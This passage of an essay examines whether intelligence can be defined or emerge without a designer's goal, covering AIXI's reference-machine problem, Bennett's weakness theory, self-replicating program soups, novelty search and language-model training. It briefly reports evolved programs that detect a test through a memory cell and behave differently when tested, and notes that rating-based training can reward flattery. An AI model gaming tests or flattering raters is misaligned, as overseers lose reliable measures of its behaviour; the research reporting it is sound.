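The result is called the dogmatic prior. It is still a universal prior, meaning that it gives some weight to every computable environment, and some universal machine produces it.

If ε = 0.01 and total reward ranges from 0 to 1, AIXI starts out about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Even if disobedience would earn the maximum reward in every other case, its expected reward is below 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because an obedient agent has the same experiences whether or not the threat is real.

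The invariance theorem still holds here, but it doesn't solve the problem. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. Translating in the other direction takes more bits. The number depends mostly on the length of the rule's description, which is short for "do nothing". So every program can have nearly the same length on two machines, and the AIXIs built on them can still behave completely differently.

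In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If a dogmatic AIXI follows a rule that gets only every third digit right, its average reward is 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. The agent's guesses have no effect on later digits, but AIXI isn't given that information. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it learns to predict well, because the threat of low rewards in the distant future no longer affects its choices.

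Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI indifferent to everything it does. The machine scrambles the agent's first *m* actions with random digits before they reach the environment, so what happens doesn't depend on what the agent chose. If the agent cares only about those *m* steps, it values every way of acting equally. They accept that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program has more than *m* bits. The construction also fails if the agent's lifetime is extended.

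The problem also affects other Bayesian agents, which start with weights on possible environments and revise them as evidence arrives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the same environments. An agent that looks further and further ahead avoids the problem in certain simple environments where no mistake is permanent, because it can learn by trying things and still recover.

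One remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever reference machine is used. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also approach the best possible performance by walking into a trap it can never escape, because poor results are the best available there.

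A commenter on the forum post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests having an operator override the agent's controls during a long learning phase, so that it sees the results of actions it would otherwise avoid. This could correct a dogmatic AIXI's false belief that those actions will be punished. But the operator has to know which actions are safe to force on the agent, so the method relies on judgement from outside the agent.

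### Swapping the weights

An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of machine as well as on the agent. Suppose the measure covered only two environments, a maze with a weight of 0.9 and a card game with a weight of 0.1. Agent A is good at the maze and agent B is good at cards.

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score if the maze has weight 0.9 | Score if the card game has weight 0.9 |
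|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

With the original weights, agent A's measured intelligence is about twice agent B's. If the weights are swapped, agent B's is about three times agent A's, although both agents behave as before. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a nine-to-one ratio of weights corresponds to a difference of only about three bits. Choosing a machine with a built-in command for shuffling cards could easily make that much difference.

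Leike and Hutter show that changing the machine can almost completely reverse agents' scores. For an AIXI built for one machine, they choose a second machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On the second machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also prove that for every computable rule for acting, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which the rule scores as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI has the highest possible score only if it is scored on the machine it was built for.

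If agent A did better than agent B in both the maze and the card game, it would score higher whatever the weights. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, which seemed to give it an advantage that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

But Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal in this sense. Any rival that does better than agent A in some environment must at some point act differently from A after the same experiences. Some computable environment leads both agents to this point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's choice and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't beat A everywhere. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve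 as a gold standard.

The proof needs environments designed to penalize one particular agent. A list of tasks that people care about, such as proving theorems and diagnosing illnesses, doesn't include an environment that permanently stops rewarding any agent that says a certain phrase. On a limited list, one system can be better than another at every task. Defining superintelligence as far exceeding the best human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks comes close to requiring this, so the weights given to the tasks hardly affect whether a system qualifies. Someone still has to choose the list, as Chollet's definition explicitly requires.

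### Looking for a natural machine

The subjectivity would disappear if mathematics could single out one machine as the natural reference. Müller tried to find one by using the difficulty of emulating unnatural machines. His unnatural machine can emulate the ordinary one by reading a single extra digit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-digit string to emulate the unnatural one. If machines emulated one another at random, a natural machine might therefore appear more often.

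He pictured this as a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at one universal machine, which reads a random binary digit. The machine then processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that other machine. If only one of the two possible digits leads to a universal machine, the walk moves to that one, whichever digit was read. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would measure how natural the machine was.

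The walk from machine to machine never settles down. Müller constructed a chain of universal machines, each of which mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself, so the walk can drift along the chain and never return. He compares this behavior to a computer virus. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller also gives a general reason to expect every such attempt to fail. We could describe the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the other way round. A program can convert either description into the other, but the two strings may have different complexities. If a set of machines is natural for one way of writing things down, a relabelled set is just as natural for the other.

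Another suggestion is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. Müller's argument still allows people to choose a machine for other reasons, such as how well its short programs match what people find simple. The resulting scores would then partly reflect those human judgments.

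### Bennett's objection to judging software alone

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, draws a much broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's work. Bennett (2023) argues that much thinking about artificial intelligence repeats the old mistake of dualists, who divided a person into a mental substance and a physical one. He calls the new version "computational dualism". It divides a machine into software, which supposedly has the intelligence, and hardware, which merely connects the software to the world.

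The objection is that software does nothing until something interprets it. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) writes this arrangement as f₁(f₂(f₃)), where f₃ is the mind or program, f₂ the body or hardware, and f₁ the local environment. Performance depends on all three together. For example, a robot's program might send a 1 to turn left and a 0 to turn right. If someone swaps the wires to the motors, the program that used to steer the robot around a pond will steer it into the water. Bennett therefore considers a claim about how well the program performs by itself to be subjective. He adds that looking only at the hardware would repeat the mistake, because the laws of physics determine what the hardware does just as the hardware determines what the software does.

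His alternative starts with states of the world instead of programs. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, sets out the main definitions, which a single roll of a die can illustrate:

- A *fact* is a set of states. "Under four" is the set {1, 2, 3}.
- An *abstraction layer* is a vocabulary of facts that a system can express. A computer or a living body can serve as one.
- A *statement* is a group of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together.
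- The *weakness* of a statement is the number of statements that include all its facts, counting the statement itself.
- A *task* is a set of inputs and a set of correct outputs. An input is a partial description of the world, and an output completes it.
- A *policy* is a statement that limits how a system completes inputs. It is correct if it allows all the correct outputs and no others.

Suppose the vocabulary is "under four", "six", "even" and "two". "Under four" can stand alone or be combined with "even", with "two" or with both, so its weakness is 4. "Six" can stand alone or be combined with "even", so its weakness is 2. Each statement contains one fact, so they are equally simple, but "under four" is weaker because it leaves more possibilities open.

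Bennett takes intelligence to be the ability to generalise from few examples. Several policies may fit the examples a learner has seen, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Occam's razor recommends the simplest policy, while Bennett recommends the weakest, because "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". He compares a weak policy to a tool with many uses, like a hammer that can also be a paperweight. He proves that if every task is equally likely, no rule makes better use of examples than picking the weakest correct policy. An agent that always does this is his upper bound on intelligence. Always finding the weakest policy is impractical, because the number of statements to compare can double with each fact in the vocabulary.

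The bound assumes that tasks are uniformly distributed. Bennett defends this by saying that the environment makes only one kind of value judgement, whether something exists, and is otherwise impartial. But treating all tasks equally is also a choice of weights, and the vocabulary determines what there is to count. We can add two facts to the example, "six, on the left half of the table" and "six, on the right half". "Six" can now stand alone or be combined with either of these. Each of those three options can include "even" or not, so the weakness of "six" rises to 6, while the weakness of "under four" is still 4. "Six" is now the weaker statement, although nothing about the die has changed. This is much like the reversal from swapping 0.9 and 0.1.

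Bennett can reply that the vocabulary is part of the physical system, not an observer's choice. That makes the measure objective for a given body in a given world, as he wants. But it doesn't show that the tasks such a body meets are equally likely, and most aren't. For example, a diagnostician sees far more colds than cases of plague.

Bennett's explanation of why simple theories tend to work is interesting even without the bound. Suppose a vocabulary contained every possible fact. The statement "even and under four" would then have a one-fact equivalent, "two", and every behaviour would likewise have a one-fact description. Simplicity would no longer distinguish between policies, and in this sense Bennett calls complexity an illusion. (The proof treats statements as equivalent if they are true in the same states, which is looser than his written definition, where equivalent statements must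 be parts of exactly the same longer statements.) Real bodies have finite vocabularies because a bounded physical system can hold only finite information. Natural selection favours bodies that can express many versatile policies, and the efficient way to do this is to give weak policies short forms. Only for this reason do short descriptions tend to generalise well.

He tested the two rules on learning to add and multiply binary numbers. Choosing weak policies worked better than choosing simple ones, especially when there were few examples. The size of the advantage is unclear because his two descriptions differ. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* reports that weak policies improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent, while the abstract of his thesis gives their rate as 110 to 500 per cent of that of simple policies. At the lower end, weak policies did 2.1 times as well as simple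 ones by the first description, but 1.1 times as well by the second. In either case, arithmetic on short binary numbers is a narrow test of a theory about all possible environments.

In the thesis, Bennett also tries to explain where goals come from. A task needs some outputs to count as correct, and he derives this from persistence. As the world changes, some things last and others don't, which he describes as natural selection applied to everything. This provides a basis for selection without a designer, but a very undemanding one. A granite boulder outlasts any animal, so persistence can't explain intelligence without some account of why certain things have to adapt to last. In his survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett adds that living things adapt more easily than current AI because they delegate control to lower levels, such as individual cells.

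### What translation restores

Bennett moves from AIXI to software in general by arguing that a program's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it. But AIXI depends on a machine in a different way. Its definition refers to a reference machine that fixes its starting beliefs, so changing that machine produces a different agent. An ordinary program can run on different hardware without behaving differently.

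Suppose program *p* plays excellent chess on machine U. The digits that make up *p* will probably do nothing useful on machine V, which uses a different code for its instructions. But V is universal, so with a translator in front of *p*, V makes the same moves as U in every position.

A computable approximation of a dogmatic AIXI would also stay dogmatic on any hardware, because its beliefs are part of the program. Fixing the dogmatism would require rewriting those beliefs. The subjectivity that Leike and Hutter found therefore doesn't apply to all software just because all software needs an interpreter.

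Part of Bennett's point still holds. A string of digits has no performance until someone specifies how to read it, and running a program through a translator takes extra time and memory. Suppose a program takes a twentieth of a second to recognise a pedestrian and apply a car's brakes. At 20 metres a second, the car travels one metre before it starts to slow down. If the translated program runs ten times more slowly, the car travels ten metres, and the same decision may come too late. A program that uses 7 gigabytes of memory fits on an 8-gigabyte computer, but not if the translator needs another two.

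Translation is also limited to the computer's own inputs and outputs. It can correct the robot with swapped wires by exchanging 1s and 0s before they reach the motors, but it can't make a robot without a camera see, because no program can recover information that never enters the machine.

The choice of machine doesn't change the result on a task that arrives as text and allows plenty of time and memory, such as proving a theorem. It does change how well a program drives a car, so anyone making a claim about the program's driving has to specify the computer's speed and memory, the sensors and the brakes.

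## Experiments in which programs evolve without a designer's goal

Researchers can fairly directly test the weaker form of the emergence claim, which is about machines with random contents or a source of chance. They fill a memory with random programs, let the programs run on one another, and watch what appears. Nobody scores the programs, so if some persist and spread, the process itself has produced the basis for selection.

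### Tierra and Avida

Early experiments began with a program that could already copy itself. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray wrote one such program, the "ancestor", and let its descendants compete for the memory of a virtual computer called Tierra. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) recounts that thousands of different programs descended from it. Some were parasites that used other programs' copying code, and hyper-parasites later evolved to exploit the parasites. A later system, Avida, gives each program its own memory. It also rewards a skill chosen by its designers, running a program faster if it can perform logical operations, whereas Tierra's programs had only to survive and copy themselves.

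Schmidgall's own experiment shows that selection can begin with little more than copying, variation and limited space. Each of his programs trained a small neural network to reproduce the program's code, then launched two slightly altered offspring. The computer had room for only 16 programs at a time, so new ones displaced the oldest. The average time a program needed to copy itself fell from 175 seconds to 41 over 500 programs. Slow programs were more likely to be displaced before they had any offspring, even though nobody scored them for speed.

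All of these systems start with a working self-replicator, so they can't show whether one would appear unaided.

### A soup of random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, did without the ancestor. Their main language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal programming language and has ten instructions. Four of them move one of two "heads" left or right along the memory, two add or subtract 1, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The experiment goes like this:

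1. Fill 131,072 programs with 64 random bytes each.
2. Pair the programs at random and join each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string from its first byte until it ends or has read 8,192 characters.
4. Cut the string in half and put both halves back in the "soup".
5. Change a few bytes at random, and return to step 2.

One round is an epoch. Instructions and data share the same bytes, so a running program can rewrite both itself and its partner.

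The researchers detected takeovers with a score that compares the variety of the individual bytes with how far a compression program can shrink the whole soup. The score is about 0 for random bytes, which are varied and don't compress, and high for a soup full of copies of one varied string, which compresses very well.

In 1,000 runs with the same settings, self-replicators took over in 40 per cent of the soups within 16,000 epochs. The starting soups rarely contained a replicator by chance, since replicators took over in only three of 1,000 soups in the first 128 epochs. That is long enough for a takeover, which happened in 22 per cent of soups that started with one handwritten replicator.

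Mutation, the random changes in step 5, made replicators appear sooner but wasn't necessary. Replicators still took over about half the soups when there was no mutation and programs were paired in a fixed sequence instead of at random. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

### How a replicator forms and takes over

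Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random 64-byte program contains two or three on average. A takeover from this start goes roughly as follows:

1. Most pairs do very little. Now and then a program copies a byte somewhere else or adds 1 to it, so some bytes gradually become more common than others.
2. One of these changes happens to complete a loop that copies a byte, moves both heads and repeats.
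3. When the program with this loop comes first in a pair, it writes itself over its partner, and the soup then holds two copies.
4. When it comes second, the other program runs first and may destroy it. Some replicators die out in this way.
5. If the copies get ahead of the losses, each one makes more, until there is little left to overwrite except other copies.

One replicator from these runs copies itself with a very short loop. Both heads start at the first byte. The loop moves the write head back one place, which takes it round to the last byte of the partner. It then copies the byte under the read head to that place, moves the read head forward, and repeats unless the next byte is zero. The partner therefore receives the program backwards, with the first byte in the last position. This would ruin most programs, but the replicator is a palindrome, like the word "level", so the reversed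 copy works just as well.

The researchers also traced a single run by labelling all 8.4 million bytes in the soup and recording where each one was copied. The first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355. It could not tolerate zeros, which end loops. After a period of "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over.

If any two programs can meet, replicators take over quickly, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs. In another version, the programs sat on a grid and could interact only with others at most two cells away. The replicators then spread as a wave, in a time proportional to the length of the grid's sides, so quadrupling the number of programs on a square grid would double the time.

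No one specified this basis for selection. The soup has a fixed number of places, so programs that copy themselves into other places persist and the others disappear. But this selects only for copying, which is all the palindrome does.

### When no replicator appears

Replicators arise much more easily in some languages than in others. In one version of the programming language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program, and replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. When the researchers adapted the same instructions to one continuous memory instead of separate programs, no replicators arose. Replication was possible there, since a handwritten replicator that they placed in this memory filled it and survived indefinitely. A different set of Forth instructions did produce replicators in a continuous memory of 65,536 bytes, after about 180 billion steps,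 which took roughly a minute.

They also tried 16-byte programs that used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80. The first replicators copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time. Later ones usually displaced them by using an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The Z80's designers had included that instruction for ordinary programmers.

The clearest failure was SUBLEQ, a universal language with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant they designed. In both versions, soups that started with a handwritten replicator often soon filled with copies, but random soups were still almost completely random after billions of executions.

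The length of the shortest replicator probably explains much of the difference. A random byte has one chance in 256 of being the one-byte Forth replicator. If all 25 bytes of the SUBLEQ replicator had to be right, the chance would be one in 2²⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁰. The real odds must be better, because other strings may also work, but they are still far worse than Forth's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect length to be important, but not the only factor. They also note that nothing in a random SUBLEQ soup makes some strings more common than others, so the soup never gets past the first step towards a takeover.

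Cotler and colleagues proved that some universal systems cannot support self-replicators. Even where replicators are possible, as in SUBLEQ, a soup of programs may run for a very long time without producing one.

### The 2026 re-analysis

A replicator can appear and die out without taking over, so counting takeovers doesn't show how hard replicators are to find. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested for replicators more directly in *BFF*. Their test pairs a candidate with random bytes, runs the pair, takes the resulting copy and repeats this for five generations, in several independent lines. The candidate passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes keep appearing in the same positions.

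The researchers, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, used this test to compare BFF with chance. They mainly used a variant of BFF with a single copying instruction, and found very similar results in other variants.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested to find a replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs running on one another in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
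| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so it makes it easier to start the two heads at the same point in the two programs. With this choice, chance needs about a fiftieth as many tests as BFF. (The paper says it is 25 times as efficient, which fits a count of BFF's interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

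Drawing entirely new programs changes far more bytes than BFF does, so the researchers also tried replacing only 2 per cent of the bytes at each step, which is close to BFF's rate. When half the new bytes were instructions, this random walk found a replicator after 2.1 million tests, still fewer than BFF needed. But when all byte values were equally likely, it took 200 million tests, forty times as many as BFF needed.

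Random search beats BFF only with some help. Making half the bytes instructions uses knowledge of the language to direct the search, whereas BFF starts with evenly distributed bytes and shifts the proportions by itself. But this help is only a simple guess about useful proportions, and it worked better than the proportions BFF arrived at. Knierim and colleagues therefore do not consider interaction between BFF programs an unusually powerful way to search.

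They also tested whether replicators must be built from smaller pieces that earlier programs had assembled. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces with too long a history of earlier joining. Even strict limits only somewhat delayed the first replicator. When they blocked all copying, so that programs could only add or subtract 1, a replicator still appeared within 50 million epochs in 40 per cent of runs. But the limits did stop replicators from taking over.

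This changes the explanation in *Computational Life* more than its results. The 2024 experiments showed that replicators can arise without mutation. The re-analysis shows that random changes alone can also produce the first replicator, often faster. Interaction therefore matters mainly for selection, because a replicator can spread only by overwriting programs it interacts with.

The figure of 29 million means that finding a replicator among evenly random programs is about as hard as guessing a particular string of 25 bits, which a modern computer can do easily. An intelligent program might be far harder to find.

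### Rewarding programs that solve problems

Replicators might go on to acquire other skills if those skills helped them to spread. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tested this with 524,288 random programs for the Z80, each 32 bytes long. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial such as *n*² + *n* to calculate. In each epoch:

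1. Each program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes is replaced at random.
2. A program selected for a possible interaction has to calculate its niche's polynomial for three inputs between 0 and 15. For *n*² + *n* and the input 5, the right answer is 30.
3. If all three answers are right, its chance of interacting rises from 0.3 to 1, minus up to 0.3 if it takes many steps.
4. Its partner is usually a neighbour, but one time in twenty it comes from anywhere in the population.
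5. If they interact, the two programs run as one string, which is then cut in half, as in BFF.

Passing the test doesn't copy a program. One that solves the polynomial but can't replicate will sooner or later vanish under one that can.

Some programs evolved to both copy themselves and do arithmetic. The first replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. Replicators that used the block-copy instruction then displaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again. One program copied itself and then doubled its input by adding the input to itself. Others squared a number by repeated addition, since the Z80 has no multiplication instruction.

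The compact replicators also took over without the test, because they survived mutation better, but they took longer. Every selected program interacted in that comparison, including those that would have failed the test, so the programs had more chances to copy themselves. They still changed more slowly, which supports the researchers' view that the tasks sped up the change.

The penalty for slow answers had an unplanned effect in a minority of runs, where programs evolved to stop early only when they were being tested. They detected the test by checking a memory cell in the simulated processor. This cell always held zero during a real interaction, but during a test it held the input, which was rarely zero. Some programs skipped the copying step during the test, where it would have wasted time.

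Occasional contact between niches let programs that had solved an easier polynomial spread into a niche with a harder one and adapt there. Without this contact, programs solved nothing harder than linear tasks such as 2*n*. When the researchers instead gave the whole population a single task in each run, it solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

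Evolving the copying mechanism made the tasks harder to solve. When the simulator copied the programs, more than 96 per cent of runs solved the average quadratic task and between 21 and 31 per cent solved each cubic one. When programs had to evolve their own way of copying, the figures were 50 to 60 per cent and 4 to 7 per cent. However, the evolved replicators reached the same solutions in a wider variety of ways.

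This experiment selects for both copying and arithmetic. Copying matters because space is limited, as in BFF, and nobody had to make it a goal. Arithmetic matters because Cicala and colleagues chose the polynomials, checked the answers and made successful programs up to about three times as likely to interact. Without that bias, nothing in the rules would favour a program that can square a number over an equally good replicator that can't. The experiment shows that replicators can acquire a skill their environment rewards, but here the designers supplied the reward.

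### Novelty search

Rewarding each step towards a goal can lead a search into a dead end, as happened with the single-task populations. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already found. They tried it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze, each controlled by a small evolving neural network. One version of the search favoured robots that finished near the exit. Novelty search favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished:

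novelty = average squared distance to the *k* nearest finishing points

Suppose *k* is 2. A robot that stops 1 and 3 units from the two nearest earlier finishing points scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5. One that stops 10 and 12 units away scores (100 + 144)/2 = 122, even if it finishes farther from the exit. A third version picked robots at random.

| | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Picking at random |
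|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs that succeeded | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and the search that rewarded closeness to the exit needed 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit. A robot stuck in one scored better than a robot on the right path, which at first led away from the exit, so rewarding closeness was no better than picking at random. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those evolved for walking.

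*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for guiding a search. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to evolve a superintelligence by rewarding programs for being close to one.

But novelty search still has a selection basis. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes it as a standard evolutionary algorithm with novelty in place of the usual score, and Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". Novelty also counts as an objective in the broad sense because it ranks outcomes, although the ranking changes as the search discovers more. Only the runs that picked robots at random had no selection basis, and they failed on 36 of 40 attempts at the hard maze.

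A person also has to decide what counts as different. The researchers compared finishing points because they cared about where the robots ended up. If they had compared wheel speeds, a robot spinning on the spot in a new rhythm would have counted as novel. *Agent Spaces* (2021) describes this subjectivity as a weakness of the method, and *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that too detailed a description of behaviour can send the search into irrelevant regions. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, however, recording a robot's position 200 times worked about as well as recording it once.

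Removing two of the maze's outer walls did far more damage. Robots could then score as novel by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022) notes that novelty search eventually behaves like a uniform random search of possible behaviours. That works in a closed maze, where robots can finish in only so many places, but not when nearly all possible behaviours are useless. Even in the closed maze, the program needed a verifier to check whether each robot had reached the exit, so that it could stop when one did.

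### What a longer or larger run could show

If someone ran a soup for a billion epochs and found programs that could learn tasks nobody had built into it, that would be strong evidence that intelligence can emerge from random programs in that language, under those rules of interaction. It would not show that every universal machine does the same, since a SUBLEQ soup might still be random after as many epochs.

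If a BFF soup failed to produce intelligence in a billion epochs, it might still do so later. The soup has about 67 million bits of memory, so even without mutation or random pairings, it might run for far longer than anyone could wait before repeating a state.

Some limits would also remain with more time or more programs. A BFF program has 64 bytes, and each interaction ends after 8,192 characters. A larger soup contains more of these programs, but not longer ones. Many small programs could in principle work together, as cells do in a body, but Cicala and colleagues' system has no mechanism for programs to solve a task jointly. They say that this and the 32-byte program length limit the complexity of the solutions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter in *Computational Life* is also fixed, so programs can rewrite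 one another but can't change what an instruction does.

Selection for copying doesn't have to lead to intelligence either. Biological evolution did get from simple replicators to brains, but Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing anything new. In the Forth experiments, some very short replicators hardly changed once they had appeared. If a simple program already copies itself reliably, extra code may only slow it down or add places where a mutation can do damage. The same replicator could then persist even if the experiment ran for a billion more epochs.

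Researchers can change the rules to avoid such dead ends, for example by allowing longer programs or adding tasks, but they would then have to decide which changes count as progress. If they tried a thousand languages and kept the one whose soup did best on a set of intelligence tests, the tests would be part of the basis for selection, even if no program in the soup was ever scored.

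## What brains and trained AI systems show about raw compute

Computers have already run for decades without becoming intelligent. Weather services run models day and night on general-purpose supercomputers. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes, calculate each box's temperature, pressure and wind a few minutes ahead from the boxes around it, then repeat. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the speed of Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world, at 10¹⁶ operations a second. In a year at full speed it could do about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, but a year of weather modelling on the same machine would have produced only forecasts.

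The weather model counts against the idea that enough computing of any kind leads to intelligence. But it follows a fixed program, like the counting program, so nothing new could appear. A neural network is a fairer comparison because the same network can be useless or skilled depending only on the numbers stored in it.

### The same network before and after training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It calculates these probabilities by multiplying and adding with its stored numbers, called weights. A typical network with a billion weights needs about two billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The number of operations is the same whether the weights are random or trained.

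Suppose the network knows 50,000 tokens and reads "The capital of France is". With random weights, it gives "Paris" a probability of about 1 in 50,000. After training, it might give "Paris" a probability of 1/2. Training uses a score called the loss, which is lower for better predictions:

loss in bits = −log₂ (probability given to the token that actually came next)

The random network's loss here is about 15.6 bits and the trained network's is 1 bit.

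Training on a token takes about six billion operations, two billion to make the prediction and four billion to work out how to change the weights. For 20 billion tokens of text, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A computer could spend the same number in other ways:

| What the computer does | What the network can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Trains on the text to lower the loss | Predicts new text far better than guessing |
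| Runs the random network over the text three times and never changes the weights | Exactly what it could do before |
| Trains on the text with every change reversed, to raise the loss | Predicts worse than guessing |
| Trains on tokens drawn at random | Predicts new random tokens no better than guessing |

The result of the second experiment is clear without running it, because the program never changes the weights. It makes all the predictions but never uses their accuracy to improve the model. Reversing the changes still involves selection, but it favors worse predictions, and random tokens contain no patterns to learn.

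Training follows a gradient rather than producing many variants and discarding the worst, as breeding does. The loss is still a basis for selection, because it determines which of the possible networks the computer ends up with. The network's design also matters. Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained language models slightly favour simple sequences.

### Predicting text and earning rewards

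Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a huge collection of text. Each prediction can be checked against the text itself, so nobody has to mark it. The text also reflects selection that people have already done. Mathematicians publish proofs that work and discard most failed attempts, and programmers share code that usually runs. A network that learns to predict such text benefits from that work without repeating it.

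Further training, called post-training, can then select for correct answers. A common form of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer, such as 17 × 23.
2. Let it write eight solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Have a program give a reward of 1 to each solution that ends in 391 and 0 to the rest.
4. Subtract the average reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
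5. Change the weights to make solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights would almost always get all eight wrong, because its chance of writing a particular ten-token solution is about one in 10⁴⁷. Pretraining makes right answers common enough for the checker to reward some.

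Until about September 2024, most developers spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Then researchers found ways to use more post-training effectively in "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pretraining needed for the same performance about tenfold. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match the performance from $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. Developers still need good problems and practice environments, which take time to design.

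A program can test code, but many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no simple checker. Developers can ask people or another model to rate the letters, but training then selects for high ratings, which flattery may earn as easily as tact. Tasks that are hard to reward in training are usually hard to measure too, so it is difficult to say how far progress on them lags behind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* asks whether models are mainly getting better at things researchers can easily measure. It suggests that this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent, but admits that it can't be more precise.

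### More capability from less training compute

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to extend post-training on a smaller model because this gave better returns, and because doing the same at GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long.

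GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 sets of test questions on a single scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09, and GPT-5, at high effort, has 2.65. On a test with a slope of 1 where GPT-4.5 scores 50 per cent, GPT-5 would score about 64 per cent. This difference in capability is about what the best models usually gain in a year.

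This one comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is enough to refute the idea that more compute in the final training run always gives a better model, but it is weaker evidence about compute in general. At high effort, GPT-5 writes long chains of reasoning, which use more compute per answer. Epoch AI says OpenAI probably also used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company may have needed this extra compute to learn how to train a better model with a smaller final run.

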